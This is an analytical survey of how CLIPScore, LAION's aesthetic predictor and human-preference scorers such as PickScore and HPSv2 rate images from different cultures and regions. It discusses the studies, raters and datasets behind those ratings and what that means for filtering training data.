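All these tests use captions of real photographs. When researchers grade image generators on the same list of prompts, a penalty on a word lowers every generator's score and mostly leaves their ranking unchanged. The harm is therefore largely limited to filtering and to comparisons between countries.

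### Words that a photograph can't confirm

CLIPScore rates a photograph of a plain bed slightly higher with the caption "American bed" than with a neutral caption, and lower with "African bed". The photograph doesn't show that the bed is either American or African. A defender of CLIPScore could say that "African bed" deserves a lower score because the picture doesn't support the claim. Agarwal and colleagues reply that a penalty for unsupported words should be about the same for every such word.

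This reply assumes that the photographs contain no clues about where they come from. Most of them probably show American and European homes, so "American bed" would often be true and "African bed" usually false. CLIP may pick up the difference from the style of the room, in which case the unequal scores would partly reflect evidence in the pictures.

The captions that people wrote themselves help answer this objection. Someone who described something in a photograph as African probably had a reason, and CLIPScore still rose when a neutral word replaced the adjective. But it isn't clear how many of the 412 cultural captions contained "African", so this result could rest on a few photographs. A better test would repeat the template experiment on photographs from African homes. If "African" still lowered the score there and "American" didn't, the objection would fail.

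### One region, several pictures

Hall and colleagues kept the text fixed and compared different pictures. They collected over 65,000 judgments from people in three regions. After quality checks, the group had 20 people in Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, 17 in Great Britain, Italy, Romania and Spain, and 23 in Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand.

Each picture showed a bag, a car, a cooking pot, a dog, a plate of food or a storefront. Some were photographs from GeoDE, a collection of everyday objects photographed in many parts of the world. Others came from two image generators, with prompts such as "car in Africa" or just "car". For each of 6,600 pictures, one judge from each region said whether the object was in the picture and which regions had similar objects and similar backgrounds.

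The generated pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia tended to be strongly stereotyped, with rudimentary buildings, simple tools and vivid colours that were rare in the real photographs. Their Region-CLIPScore could be 2 to 5 points higher than that of generated pictures of Europe or of real photographs. On the scale of 100 times the cosine, 2 to 5 points is a cosine gap of 0.02 to 0.05, at least as large as the drop from adding "African" to a caption.

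People who live in a region often disagreed with outsiders about these pictures. Outside judges were less willing to accept plain pictures and more willing to accept rural scenes and rudimentary infrastructure as typical of Africa and Southeast Asia. One judge in Europe, explaining how to recognise an African background, wrote that "houses were not developed". Outsiders also more readily accepted clichés about Europe, such as saucy pasta or meat and potatoes as typical European food.

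The evidence that stereotypes raise the score is still indirect, because Hall and colleagues compared groups of pictures and did not test whether the more stereotyped pictures scored higher. One of their generators builds its pictures from CLIP image vectors, which could raise its CLIP scores for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. The pictures of Europe partly address this concern, because they came from the same two generators and did not show the same increase. But they are an imperfect control, because they were scored against a text that names a different region. Comparing generated pictures of Africa with real photographs from Africa avoids that problem, since both can be scored against the same text.

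CLIP similarity did not increase for Europe, even though the generated pictures of Europe were exaggerated too. Many had cobbled alleys that the real photographs rarely showed. This may be because cobbled alleys are common in web pictures generally, which makes them weaker evidence that a picture matches the word "Europe" than thatched huts are for "Africa". That explanation would follow from the earlier argument that CLIP gives higher scores to distinctive features.

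If the score rewards outsiders' clichés, it should also agree better with out-of-region judges than with in-region ones. Hall and colleagues' results do not settle whether it does. At similar Region-CLIPScores, in-region judges accepted a larger share of the real photographs than out-of-region judges did, with the widest gap for Southeast Asia. But in-region judges accepted more real photographs in general, so this difference is little evidence of which group the score agrees with better.

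Other researchers have used more elaborate texts for the same purpose. *CuRe* describes work that compares each picture with the sentence "This image is culturally relevant to" followed by the region's name. This rewording doesn't obviously help, since the score still depends on CLIP having learned which things belong to which region.

### Objects, incomes and resemblance

CLIPScore did much better when the text named only an object. One of the two generators, which Hall and colleagues call LDM 2.1, often left out the bag, car or cooking pot it was supposed to draw, and its low Object-CLIPScores helped identify these failures. The best threshold was about 0.21 for the real photographs and the other generator, and 0.25 for LDM 2.1.

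The score worked about equally well for judges in all three regions, which is good evidence for using it to check objects. But how the researchers selected judges may have made the regions look more alike. They removed judges who recognised fewer than 90% of the objects in the real photographs. This excludes careless judges, but it could also exclude people with a different idea of what a cooking pot looks like. Even after this filtering, judges in Southeast Asia rejected some generated storefronts that outsiders accepted, and judges in Africa did the same with generated cooking pots. People from the same region also sometimes disagreed about cooking pots in real photographs.

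A score can work equally well for judges everywhere and still work less well for pictures from some places. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023) tested CLIP on photographs of household objects from homes at different income levels. CLIP scores rose with income, with a rank correlation of 0.35, and peaked for upper-middle-income homes. The poorest quarter had the lowest average score with all three versions of CLIP tested. In the lowest income group, about 75% of the photographs scored below 0.25. If the texts in the two studies are comparable, most of these pictures would fail the stricter of the two object thresholds.

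This penalty comes from the picture and occurs even when the text doesn't mention Africa or any other place. It supports the view that CLIP works best on the kinds of homes most common in its training data, although income and geography overlap and the correlation alone can't separate them. A cooking fire in a poor home may also look so different from a stove in a rich one that the same name doesn't fit both equally well. Words had the opposite effect, with "cheap" slightly raising the score and "expensive" lowering it, so CLIP's response to words about wealth doesn't reliably predict its response to pictures of it.

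Hall and colleagues also tested CLIP's image encoder without any text. They showed judges a reference picture and two others, and asked which of the two contained the more similar object. (They also asked which was more appealing, and people agreed less about that.) The researchers then compared the distances between the pictures' vectors:

gap = |f(reference) − f(farther)|² − |f(reference) − f(closer)|²

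Here f turns a picture into a vector, and "closer" and "farther" refer to distance from the reference picture. When the gap was small, people chose the closer picture about half the time, as expected from guessing. When it was large, they chose it almost every time. CLIP's vectors matched people's choices better than vectors from Inceptionv3, an older network, and about as well as vectors from DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone. The results varied little with where the judges lived or which region the pictures showed. This suggests that much of the regional problem arises when CLIP relates pictures to words, although comparing two pictures of bags is easier than judging whether a bag looks Indonesian.

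### Asking people about their own surroundings

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, showed 540 people in 27 countries generated pictures of ten common things, including houses, weddings, festivals and kitchens. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture reflected their own surroundings. Half of the prompts named the participant's country, which raised the average rating from 2.39 to 3.49.

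Basu and colleagues then tried to replace the participants with CLIP, scoring each picture against a text such as "high definition image of a typical house in Japan". The scores reflected the large difference between the two kinds of prompt. Where participants preferred the pictures from the prompt with the country's name, CLIP's scores matched their preference 98.7% of the time for DALL-E 2 and 96.4% for Stable Diffusion. But the Pearson correlation between CLIP's scores and the participants' was 0.01 among pictures whose prompts named a country, and 0.34 among the rest. When pictures were compared in pairs, CLIP's scores matched people's choice of the more representative one 52.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

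When the prompt named their country, participants gave DALL-E 2 an average rating of 3.78 and Stable Diffusion 3.19, but the two generators' CLIP scores did not differ significantly.

A likely explanation is that CLIP detects whether a picture contains signs of a country but not whether those signs are accurate. Without a country in the prompt, some pictures happen to resemble Japan and others don't, and CLIP can detect that difference. With "Japan" in the prompt, nearly all the pictures contain some sign of Japan. Good pictures then differ from bad ones mostly in accuracy, and CLIP's score contains almost no information about that.

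If CLIP similarity strongly favoured stereotypes that local people dislike, the correlation would be negative, so a correlation near zero fits better with a failure to detect cultural errors. More recently, *CultureScore* (2026) found a negative correlation (rho = −0.22) between CLIPScore and human judgments of cultural faithfulness in generated videos, but it narrowly missed statistical significance.

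Basu and colleagues' sample is also too narrow to settle the question for the countries of most concern. South Africa was the only African country among the 27, and Nigeria and Indonesia provided only two participants each, too few to include. Correlations that combine countries can also understate how well CLIP ranks pictures within each country. If CLIP scores are lower for texts that mention Latvia than for those that mention Italy, the difference adds noise even if CLIP ranks the Latvian pictures perfectly. The pairwise comparison avoids this problem if both pictures concern the same country, and in that comparison CLIP shows almost no ability to rank them.

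### Typical pictures with a wrong detail

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, January 2026) tests whether scorers favour typical pictures that contradict the prompt over less typical ones that match it. The test draws on the idea in psychology that people regard some members of a category as more typical than others. For example, a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does.

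Suppose the prompt describes a bird beside exactly two rocks. One picture shows a penguin beside two rocks, which is correct but untypical. The other shows a robin beside three rocks, which is typical but wrong. The scorer fails if it gives the second picture a score at least as high as the first. Roy and colleagues built thousands of such pairs with an image generator, filtered them with a vision-language model and tested scorers on 1,000 examples:

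| Scorer | Failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| CLIPScore | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 70.2% |
| VQAScore | over 45% |
| GPT-4o as judge | over 45% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 24.1% |
| Human judges | 0% |

A scorer that ignored the number of rocks and had no preference between penguins and robins would fail half the time. CLIPScore fails 71.6% of the time, which indicates that, besides being unable to count, it tends to score the typical picture higher. The wrong detail doesn't lower the score enough to compensate.

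The part of the test about people is the most relevant to culture, and its design can separate a preference for Americans from a preference for stereotypes. Roy and colleagues paired American, Nigerian, Indian and Mexican people with good and bad traits, and did the same for religious groups and sexual orientations. For a prompt about "a rich person", the correct picture might show a rich Nigerian and the wrong one a rich American. For "a poor person", they reversed the roles, so the correct picture showed a poor American and the wrong one a poor Nigerian. The prompts didn't mention nationality.

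If a scorer favoured pictures of Americans and ignored the other details, it would choose the wrong picture for "rich" and the correct one for "poor". With equal numbers of good and bad traits, it would fail half the time, and wrong and correct pictures would have similar average scores. CLIPScore, which did particularly badly on people and animals, instead gave the wrong pictures of people an average of 0.68 and the correct ones 0.54. This suggests that its scores follow the stereotype of rich Americans and poor Nigerians more than any general preference for Americans.

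The conclusion is tentative because the results combine nationality with religion and sexual orientation and don't separate good traits from bad ones. The pictures were also imperfect, since human judges gave the supposedly correct pictures of people an average of only 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for the wrong ones. The human check was small, with five judges who all had experience in machine learning and scored 300 picture-text pairs. On those pairs, CLIPScore gave the correct pictures of objects a higher average than the wrong ones (0.60 against 0.51), so it prefers the typical less consistently for objects than the overall failure rate suggests.

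### From continents to streets

CLIP's response to place names becomes very weak at a finer scale. *GeoFidelity-Bench* (Tan, 2026) tested whether generated street scenes resemble the particular streets named in their prompts. It covers 112 stretches of named streets in 25 cities, with real photographs of each. Six generators produced four pictures per street from prompts that gave the street, neighbourhood, city and country.

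Tan used DINOv2 to compare each generated picture with photographs of the correct street and of up to four other streets, two of them in the same city. Real photographs set aside for this test matched the correct street 86% of the time, compared with 40% for generated pictures.

CLIP scores were almost useless for identifying the successful pictures. When a random set of four pictures that all matched the correct street was compared with a random set in which at least one didn't, the fully matching set had the higher CLIP score 50.8% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. In the quarter of sets with the highest CLIP scores, 46.4% contained no picture that matched the correct street, compared with 47.3% of all sets.

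Tan also ran a test much like the one with African beds, keeping the pictures fixed and putting false place names in the text. A wrong street name lowered the cosine by an average of 0.0018, and a wrong neighbourhood by 0.0021. Changing both lowered it by 0.0047, about a quarter of the drop from 0.28 to 0.26 that "African" would cause. Depending on which names were wrong, 35% to 42% of the sets scored at least as high with the false text as with the true text.

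This result supports the view that CLIPScore is a coarse measure with a narrow purpose. Few captions name a particular side street, and a person who doesn't know the city couldn't check one either. It is less clear that CLIPScore is equally coarse everywhere, because only six of the 112 streets are in Africa and Tan does not report the CLIP results by region. The measure of success also comes from another network, whose similarity scores may not match the judgments of people who live on the street.

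The coarseness could help explain why stereotyped images score higher. If a score responds to broad signs of a continent but hardly at all to the accuracy of local details such as kerbs, shopfronts and road markings, adding more of those broad signs can raise it.

### How a penalty and a reward can both hold

The penalty on "African" and the reward for African clichés come from different comparisons. These invented cosines show how both can occur in the same scorer:

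| Text | Ordinary paved street in Accra | Dirt road with thatched huts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "a street" | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| "a street in Africa" | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Agarwal and colleagues compared scores down the first column, where the picture stays the same and the added word lowers the score by 0.02. Hall and colleagues compared scores along the bottom row, where the text stays the same and the stereotyped picture scores 0.04 higher, so the two findings can both be true.

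A single cause could even produce both. The formula in the previous section takes the logarithm of how distinctive a kind of picture is for a text, a ratio that came to 0.8 for paved streets and 100 for huts in the example with "Africa". Leaving out the constant, the two scores are

paved street: log(0.8) = −0.22

huts: log(100) = 4.61

A caption that is equally likely to accompany any picture would give both pictures a score of 0. The caption "Africa" gives the huts a positive score and the ordinary street a negative one, because the street is slightly less common with that caption than in general.

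This account fits several of the odder results. Captions with the word "expensive" probably accompany pictures of luxury goods, so the word would lower the score of an ordinary sofa, just as "African" lowers the score of an ordinary bed. "American" would lower scores only a little, because pictures from the English-speaking web already look fairly American. "Oceanian" is so rare that CLIP may have learned little from it. The account doesn't require CLIP to associate Africa with anything unpleasant.

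An unpleasant association could still add a penalty of its own. In a simple model, the score would be

s(picture, text) = match(picture, text) + tone(text)

where tone is lower for texts that CLIP places near unpleasant words. Tone is the same for every picture scored against one text, so it can't explain why huts outscore paved streets for "a street in Africa". It could explain part of the loss when someone adds "African" to a caption. If tone were the whole cause of that loss, the word would lower the scores of both pictures by the same amount. If distinctiveness were the cause, the word would lower the score of the ordinary picture and raise that of the stereotyped one.

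Researchers could test whether CLIP similarity favours the West or the stereotype by scoring real African photographs and stereotyped generated pictures against texts with and without the region's name. People who live in the places shown would need to judge which pictures are ordinary and which are stereotyped. Hall and colleagues have collected suitable pictures and many of the judgments, so computing the scores is much of the remaining work.

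## Whose taste the aesthetic and preference scorers learned

CLIPScore reflects how people on the web pair pictures with text. Aesthetic predictors and preference scorers also reflect the judgments of people who rated pictures or chose between them, so their taste is another possible source of cultural bias. LAION's aesthetic predictor is a good place to look for this bias because its score depends only on the picture.

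### Three sets of ratings

Taylor and colleagues reconstructed the predictor's history from a blog post, code, data repositories and an unlisted video by Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of LAION. He built the predictor alone, using three collections of pictures that people had rated from 1 to 10.

AVA (Aesthetic Visual Analysis) holds photographs from an English-language contest website, where photographers entered pictures on a set theme and voters scored them. SAC (Simulacra Aesthetic Captions) holds AI-generated pictures. Users submitted more than forty thousand prompts and rated the results, according to Biderman's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*. Schuhmann added LAION-Logos to improve the scoring of pictures that contain text.

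| Rating set | Pictures | Share of all pictures | Average ratings per picture | Who rated them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AVA | 255,530 | 60% | 210 | voters on a contest site, 2002–2012 |
| SAC | 146,372 | 34% | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 6% | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Schuhmann put each collection into the training data once, because he liked the results of that mixture best. A picture therefore counted the same whether one person or 200 people had rated it, and a single SAC rating counted about 175 times as much as a single contest vote. SAC's 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of its ratings. Since SAC supplied 34% of the pictures, about 50 people determined roughly 30% of the ratings that the predictor learned to reproduce.

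Nobody recorded which countries the raters came from, but it is plausible that most were Western. SAC's documentation warns that its raters were largely "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), though its developer assumed this without surveying them. Taylor and colleagues infer from the language of the site and the years in question that the contest voters were mostly Western too.

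The raters also had unusual interests. In *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste*, Caldas Vianna (2023) points out that people who rate pictures for such projects are mostly already interested in synthetic images and know where to vote. According to SAC's documentation, a leaning towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects is to be expected. Such a narrow taste isn't necessarily a national one, since a fantasy fan in Jakarta might agree with SAC's volunteers more often than a retired farmer in Ohio would.

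Pooling the ratings caused another problem, because contest voters judged how good a photograph was for its theme and their votes are comparable only within a theme. Photographs on unhappy themes such as fear tended to get lower votes. The predictor may therefore give lower scores to sombre subjects, and a picture of a funeral could lose points for its mood in any country. The photographs in AVA that divided voters most were often unconventional. The dataset includes the full spread of votes for this reason, but Schuhmann trained the predictor on the averages.

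### The museum test

To see what the predictor rates highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They looked mainly at pictures that scored 6.5 or more, the cut-off for the most selective set that LAION published. Only 177 pictures (0.07%) reached it, all by Western or Japanese artists.

The museum's departments did very unequally. The percentages here follow from the counts that Taylor and colleagues report:

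| Department | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 (21.1%) | 35 (1.5%) |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 (8.2%) | 15 (0.2%) |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 (0.7%) | 13 (0.02%) |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 (4.1%) | 60 (0.2%) |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 (3.9%) | 49 (0.4%) |
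| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 (0.03%) | 1 (0.003%) |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 (0.02%) | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 (0.1%) | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 (0.02%) | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues read these results as evidence that the predictor judges art by white Western taste. The gap between 1.5% of European paintings and none of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania does seem to support this. At the lower threshold of 5, which the developers of the first Stable Diffusion applied, most of the European paintings would pass and most of the pictures from the Asian, Islamic and African departments would fail.

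### Medium or culture

The departments differ in what their pictures show as well as in culture. Pictures of paintings show a scene, such as a harbour or a face, while pictures of vases or masks show an object, usually alone against a plain background. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may partly explain the results.

European art is split between a department for paintings and one for sculpture and decorative arts, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much the medium matters. The paintings reached a score of 6 more than 600 times as often as the sculpture and decorative arts did. The two groups also differ in period and subject, but the gap between them is far larger than the roughly fivefold gap between Asian art and European paintings.

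When objects are compared with objects, Europe's advantage almost disappears. The median is 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts and 4.71 for the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Even the zeros are unremarkable. If the African, American and Oceanian works had reached 6 at the same rate as the European objects, the expected number would be

6,191 × 12 / 37,709 ≈ 2

When the expected number is 2, chance alone would produce a zero about one time in seven. At 6.5 the expected number is 0.16, so zero is by far the most likely result. Greek and Roman art, which Europeans have long treated as the root of their own tradition, has the lowest median in the museum.

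Asian Art is harder to interpret because the department holds both pictures and objects, and Taylor and colleagues don't give the proportions. If paintings and prints made up just under a fifth of its 30,597 entries and accounted for all of its scores of 6 or more, they would have passed at the same rate as European paintings. A larger share would mean a lower pass rate.

The top 177 include 60 Japanese woodblock prints, which doesn't easily fit a simple Western preference. Taylor and colleagues respond that "eastern" aesthetics have fascinated Western artists for centuries, so a Western judge could be expected to like these prints. This may be right, but it makes the claim of a Western preference hard to test, since low scores for Japanese prints would also have supported it. Western modernists also drew on African sculpture, but that did not raise African sculpture's scores.

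The prints are also a narrow sample of Japanese art. Katsushika Hokusai made 32 of the 177 top pictures and Utagawa Hiroshige made 23, and both are known for landscapes. Hokusai's images are among the most familiar on the English-speaking web.

One detail does point to culture. Exactly 60 pictures in the Asian department scored 6.5 or more, the same number as the woodblock prints. If these are the same 60, which seems likely, no Chinese, Korean or Indian painting in the department reached the threshold, although many are flat pictures of landscapes and people. But this could also be because many Chinese paintings are in ink with little colour, or because CLIP works on a small square image, so a long scroll has to be cropped or shrunk until little detail is left.

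The museum's records could settle much of this, because they list the medium and culture of each work. A researcher could fit a model such as

score = medium + subject + quality of the photograph + culture + remainder

and check whether the culture term is still large after the other terms have done their work. In plainer terms, the model would compare Chinese landscapes with European landscapes and bronze heads from Benin with bronze heads from Florence. For everyday subjects, GeoDE's photographs would serve the same purpose. People who know both traditions would also have to judge the works equally good.

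A filter that discards pictures of carved and woven objects removes more of the art of cultures that put their effort into carving and weaving, even if the predictor has no preference for any culture. But the remedy depends on the cause, because new raters from Lagos might not help if they too prefer a painted harbour to a catalogue photograph of a stool.

### Realism in Western art

Taylor and colleagues repeated the test on WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 works, mostly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Culture varies much less here than in the museum, but the scores still vary widely:

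| Genre or style | Pictures | Median score | Scored 6.5 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cityscape | 4,602 | 5.97 | 11.7% |
| Portrait | 14,112 | 5.90 | 4.9% |
| Landscape | 13,358 | 5.87 | 3.8% |
| Abstract painting | 4,968 | 4.94 | 0% |
| Impressionism | 13,060 | 5.89 | 4.9% |
| Realism | 10,733 | 5.87 | 5.9% |
| Cubism | 2,235 | 5.50 | 0.5% |
| Pop Art | 1,483 | 5.05 | 0.1% |

Of 762 works by Pablo Picasso, one scored 6.5 or more, and none of the 479 by Salvador Dalí or the 107 by Andy Warhol did. By contrast, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard reached 6.5. Cortès and Blanchard were French painters of city scenes and far less influential than the other three.

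Cortès and Blanchard probably account for most of the lead that cityscapes have over landscapes. If WikiArt lists all their works as cityscapes, the pass rate for everyone else's cityscapes is

(539 − 376) / (4,602 − 384) = 3.9%

which is almost the same as the rate for landscapes. The predictor doesn't favour city streets in general so much as this particular treatment of them.

A preference for attractive, recognisable scenes fits the predictor's scores better than "photorealism", the description that Taylor and colleagues suggest. In a sample they looked through by eye, all 27 pictures with scores of 6.5 or more showed nature, cities or people, while half of the 40 with scores under 5.5 showed inanimate objects. Photorealism fits only part of the evidence. It does not explain the scores of Japanese woodblock prints, which use outlines and flat colour, or why Impressionist paintings, with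 their loose brushwork and visible dabs of colour, have a slightly higher median than Realist ones. The museum's photographs also scored lower than its European paintings, although their age and lack of colour may have lowered their scores.

This taste matches the raters' hobbies quite well. Photographers enter landscapes, skylines and portraits in contests, but seldom pictures of a pot on a grey background. The web pictures that LAION selected show the same pattern. In its set of pictures with scores of 6.5 or more, the top 25 web domains supply about 52%, and many are sites such as 500px, SmugMug and DeviantArt, where photographers and artists show or sell their work. In the larger set, with a cut-off of 4.5, the top 25 domains supply about 36% and are mainly shops, stock-photo sites and web hosts.

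### What the captions add

Taylor and colleagues also checked which words occur unusually often in the captions of high-scoring web pictures, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log( P(word and high score) / (P(word) × P(high score)) )

PMI is 0 if a word and a high score occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Words for Asian and African people had higher values than words for Europeans, and words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had higher values than words for Jews and Muslims. Neither ranking is consistent with a preference for the West.

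The result for Africa may have little to do with people, because a search for "African" also finds captions about African elephants and African sunsets, and the predictor tends to score wildlife and landscape photographs highly. One of the 25 main sources of high-scoring pictures is a small nature photography agency. Caption writers' habit of treating whiteness as the default may also explain the low value for Europeans. Either way, the captions are weak evidence about how the predictor scores pictures of different countries. They provide no evidence about pictures with captions in other languages, because the collection contains only English ones.

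### Would other raters have chosen differently?

The raters' countries matter only if people elsewhere would have given different ratings. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Aesthetics in Visual Training Datasets*, Offerman (2023) asked crowdworkers how much they liked a picture, using LAION's wording. Their region made no difference to their ratings. The LAION predictor's scores partly matched those ratings and differed from them most at the extremes.

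The samples were small and all the pictures showed buildings, so a moderate difference between regions could have gone unnoticed. *Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (2025) is much larger, with 401,403 judgments from 4,835 people in ten countries, and reports some universal patterns. But it used simple shapes, colours and sounds, and people who agree about those might still disagree about what a bride should wear.

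Offerman's result is a reason to be cautious about blaming Western raters for the predictor's faults. Raters from other countries might have produced a similar predictor of general visual appeal. Where raters come from seems more likely to matter for pictures whose appeal depends on knowing what they depict, but the LAION ratings include no separate test of those pictures.

### Who chose for PickScore and HPSv2

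For preference scorers, the prompts matter as well as the raters, because people can express a preference only about the pictures they are shown.

Kirstain and colleagues recruited PickScore's users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and required a Gmail or Discord account. The training choices came from 4,375 people, who made an average of about 133 each. Kirstain and colleagues published no information about the users' countries. China blocks most of these services, so few of the users can have been in mainland China. Most were probably comfortable in English.

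The method has one advantage for cultural subjects. People judged pictures for prompts they had written themselves, so a Ghanaian who asked for a Ghanaian wedding would also have decided which picture was better. A hired rater might know nothing about the subject. Kirstain et al. found that friends and colleagues who tried to guess the users' choices were right only 68.0% of the time, less often than PickScore.

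But this helps only if people wrote such prompts. The examples that Kirstain and colleagues print include a panda as a mad scientist, a portrait of Darth Vader and a product photo of sneakers. Wu and colleagues report that 34.9% of the examples in Pick-a-Pic, the resulting collection of choices, have a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight in training, which reduces the influence of repeated prompts but can't add prompts that nobody wrote.

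Fifty contractors ranked pictures for HPSv2, and seven others checked the rankings. Wu and colleagues criticise datasets from anonymous internet users as hard to check for bias. They report their own raters' ages, education and hours, but not their country. The contractors earned 20 to 25 Chinese yuan an hour, and their guidelines warned that machine translation could garble names, so most of them probably lived in China and read the prompts in Chinese. If so, one of the two best-known preference scorers learned mostly from non-Western raters.

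The guidelines asked for rankings by both "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". They also said what to do when beauty and accuracy conflict:

- A more attractive and cleaner picture ranks above one that follows the prompt better. In the example for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a well-drawn cat with elf ears instead of horns beats a distorted one.
- The prompt decides only when two pictures are about equally appealing.
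- Raters should take special care with capitalised names, and should look up unfamiliar terms online.

Under these rules, an attractive picture of the wrong ceremony should rank above a poorly made picture of the right one. The advice on names would help with "Diwali" but might not help with "kente" or "jollof", which people usually write in lower case. A rater who sees a plausible translation has no particular reason to look anything up.

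Wu and colleagues took about a quarter of the training prompts from captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the rest from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by users of an image generator. They had ChatGPT rewrite each DiffusionDB prompt as one plain sentence because many were full of style words. About 15% named the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, for example. The rewriting also removed some cultural content. One prompt asked for the goddess Isis as a "renaissance oil painting", but the cleaned version mentions only a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess, so a rater couldn't reward a picture for matching the requested Renaissance style. The cleaning was uneven, though, and another prompt kept its reference to the Japanese illustrator Yoshitaka Amano.

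### How far the two groups agree

Comparing the two scorers indirectly tests how much the raters' backgrounds matter. PickScore, which was trained on the choices of English-speaking internet users, matched the HPSv2 contractors' choices 79.8% of the time, about as often as the contractors matched one another (78.1%). HPSv2 itself matched their choices 83.3% of the time.

This suggests that the two groups share much of their taste, at least on these prompts. But the test is easy, because many of the pairs set a good generator against a poor one. Contractors agreed with each other 93% of the time on pictures from one such pair of generators, but only 62% of the time on another pair with more similar results. A difference in cultural taste would matter most in the close cases. The scorers' agreement may also come partly from CLIP, since both are fine-tuned versions of the same kind of large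 CLIP model.

They do differ in some respects. Shen and colleagues, for example, found opposite tastes in brightness and colour. This may not reflect a difference between Chinese and Western taste, because the two datasets also have different prompts, generators and instructions. To isolate the effect of the raters, people in several countries would have to compare the same pairs under the same guidelines.

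The early choices still influence new generators. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a later version of Pick-a-Pic with 851,293 pairs, along with the HPSv2 data. Pham and colleagues evaluate their models with PickScore, HPSv3 and ImageReward and drop CLIPScore and aesthetic predictors, arguing that scorers trained on human judgments agree better with human preferences. That is probably true on average, but nobody knows where most of the people included in that average live.

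### A preference for the conventional

Most direct tests have examined things other than culture. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) examined both datasets and their scorers for ethnic and gender bias.

In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested whether scorers accept pictures that are meant to look unconventional. A language model rewrote 300 everyday captions to ask for things like dim light, blur or clashing colours, and a generator made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite. Each scorer received the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and was correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that followed the prompt better. Another model decided which picture that was, and its answers agreed well with human judgments.

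| Scorer | Chose the correct picture |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP, without preference training | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Plain CLIP did better than every preference scorer in this table, so the prompts can't have been too hard for a model of its type. Preference training seems to have taught the scorers to favor ordinary beauty over matching the prompt. HPSv2.1, a later version of HPSv2, did much worse than PickScore, as one might expect if its raters followed guidelines similar to HPSv2's.

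Guo and colleagues tested style rather than culture, but the same tendency could make scorers misrank cultural pictures. For the prompt "a village kitchen with a wood fire", an accurate picture might be dark and smoky, and a brighter, tidier kitchen could score higher even if nobody disliked the village.

The scorers are not biased toward European high culture either. Pierre-Auguste Renoir's *Flower Study* got an HPSv2 cosine of 0.188, about three standard deviations below the average for a set of AI-generated pictures (mean 0.30, standard deviation 0.036). Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, where polished AI pictures typically score 10 to 15. About 10,000 artworks of many styles also scored well below AI-generated pictures, and on some scorers they scored below the output of early generators.

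These scorers learned mainly from generated pictures and photographs, so they may give paintings low scores simply because they saw few of them in training. Guo and colleagues reply that low scores steer generators away from such styles whatever the reason. That is a fair point about the effect, but like the museum test, it doesn't establish the cause. "Western taste" is still an odd label for a preference for glossy AI pictures over Renoir. The preference looks more like the taste of people who use image generators, or a bias toward the kind of pictures generators produce.

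### Adding cultural judgments

Some researchers have started to collect the judgments that the older datasets lack. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (July 2026) describes a scorer trained on human judgments of cultural fit. In one example, annotators rejected a picture because it showed traditional Japanese taiko drums in an unnatural way, and the new scorer also gave that picture the lower score. Another rejected picture had the wrong surroundings and the wrong food. Three chosen examples can't establish how reliable the scorer is, but they show the kind of mistake that a rater would need local knowledge to notice, and that raters following the HPSv2 guidelines would overlook in an otherwise prettier picture.

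Pick-a-Pic attaches an anonymous identifier to each user, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these identifiers to learn separate preferences for the 631 users who had made the most choices. The same approach could show whether taste varies more between countries than between individuals in one country, but researchers would first have to ask the users where they live.

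## Whether CLIP filtering makes training data more Western

An aesthetic threshold removes images that a particular group of raters would probably have scored low. CLIP filtering usually happens earlier and removes far more. If CLIP gives lower cosine similarities to image-text pairs from some parts of the world, every model trained on the remaining pairs has less training data from those places, whichever scorer its developers use later.

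### From web page to training set

The pairs come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A program collects every picture with alt text, a description for people who can't see the picture. Alt text is often poor. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page pictures had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had something useless such as "blank". Site owners write much of the rest for search engines.

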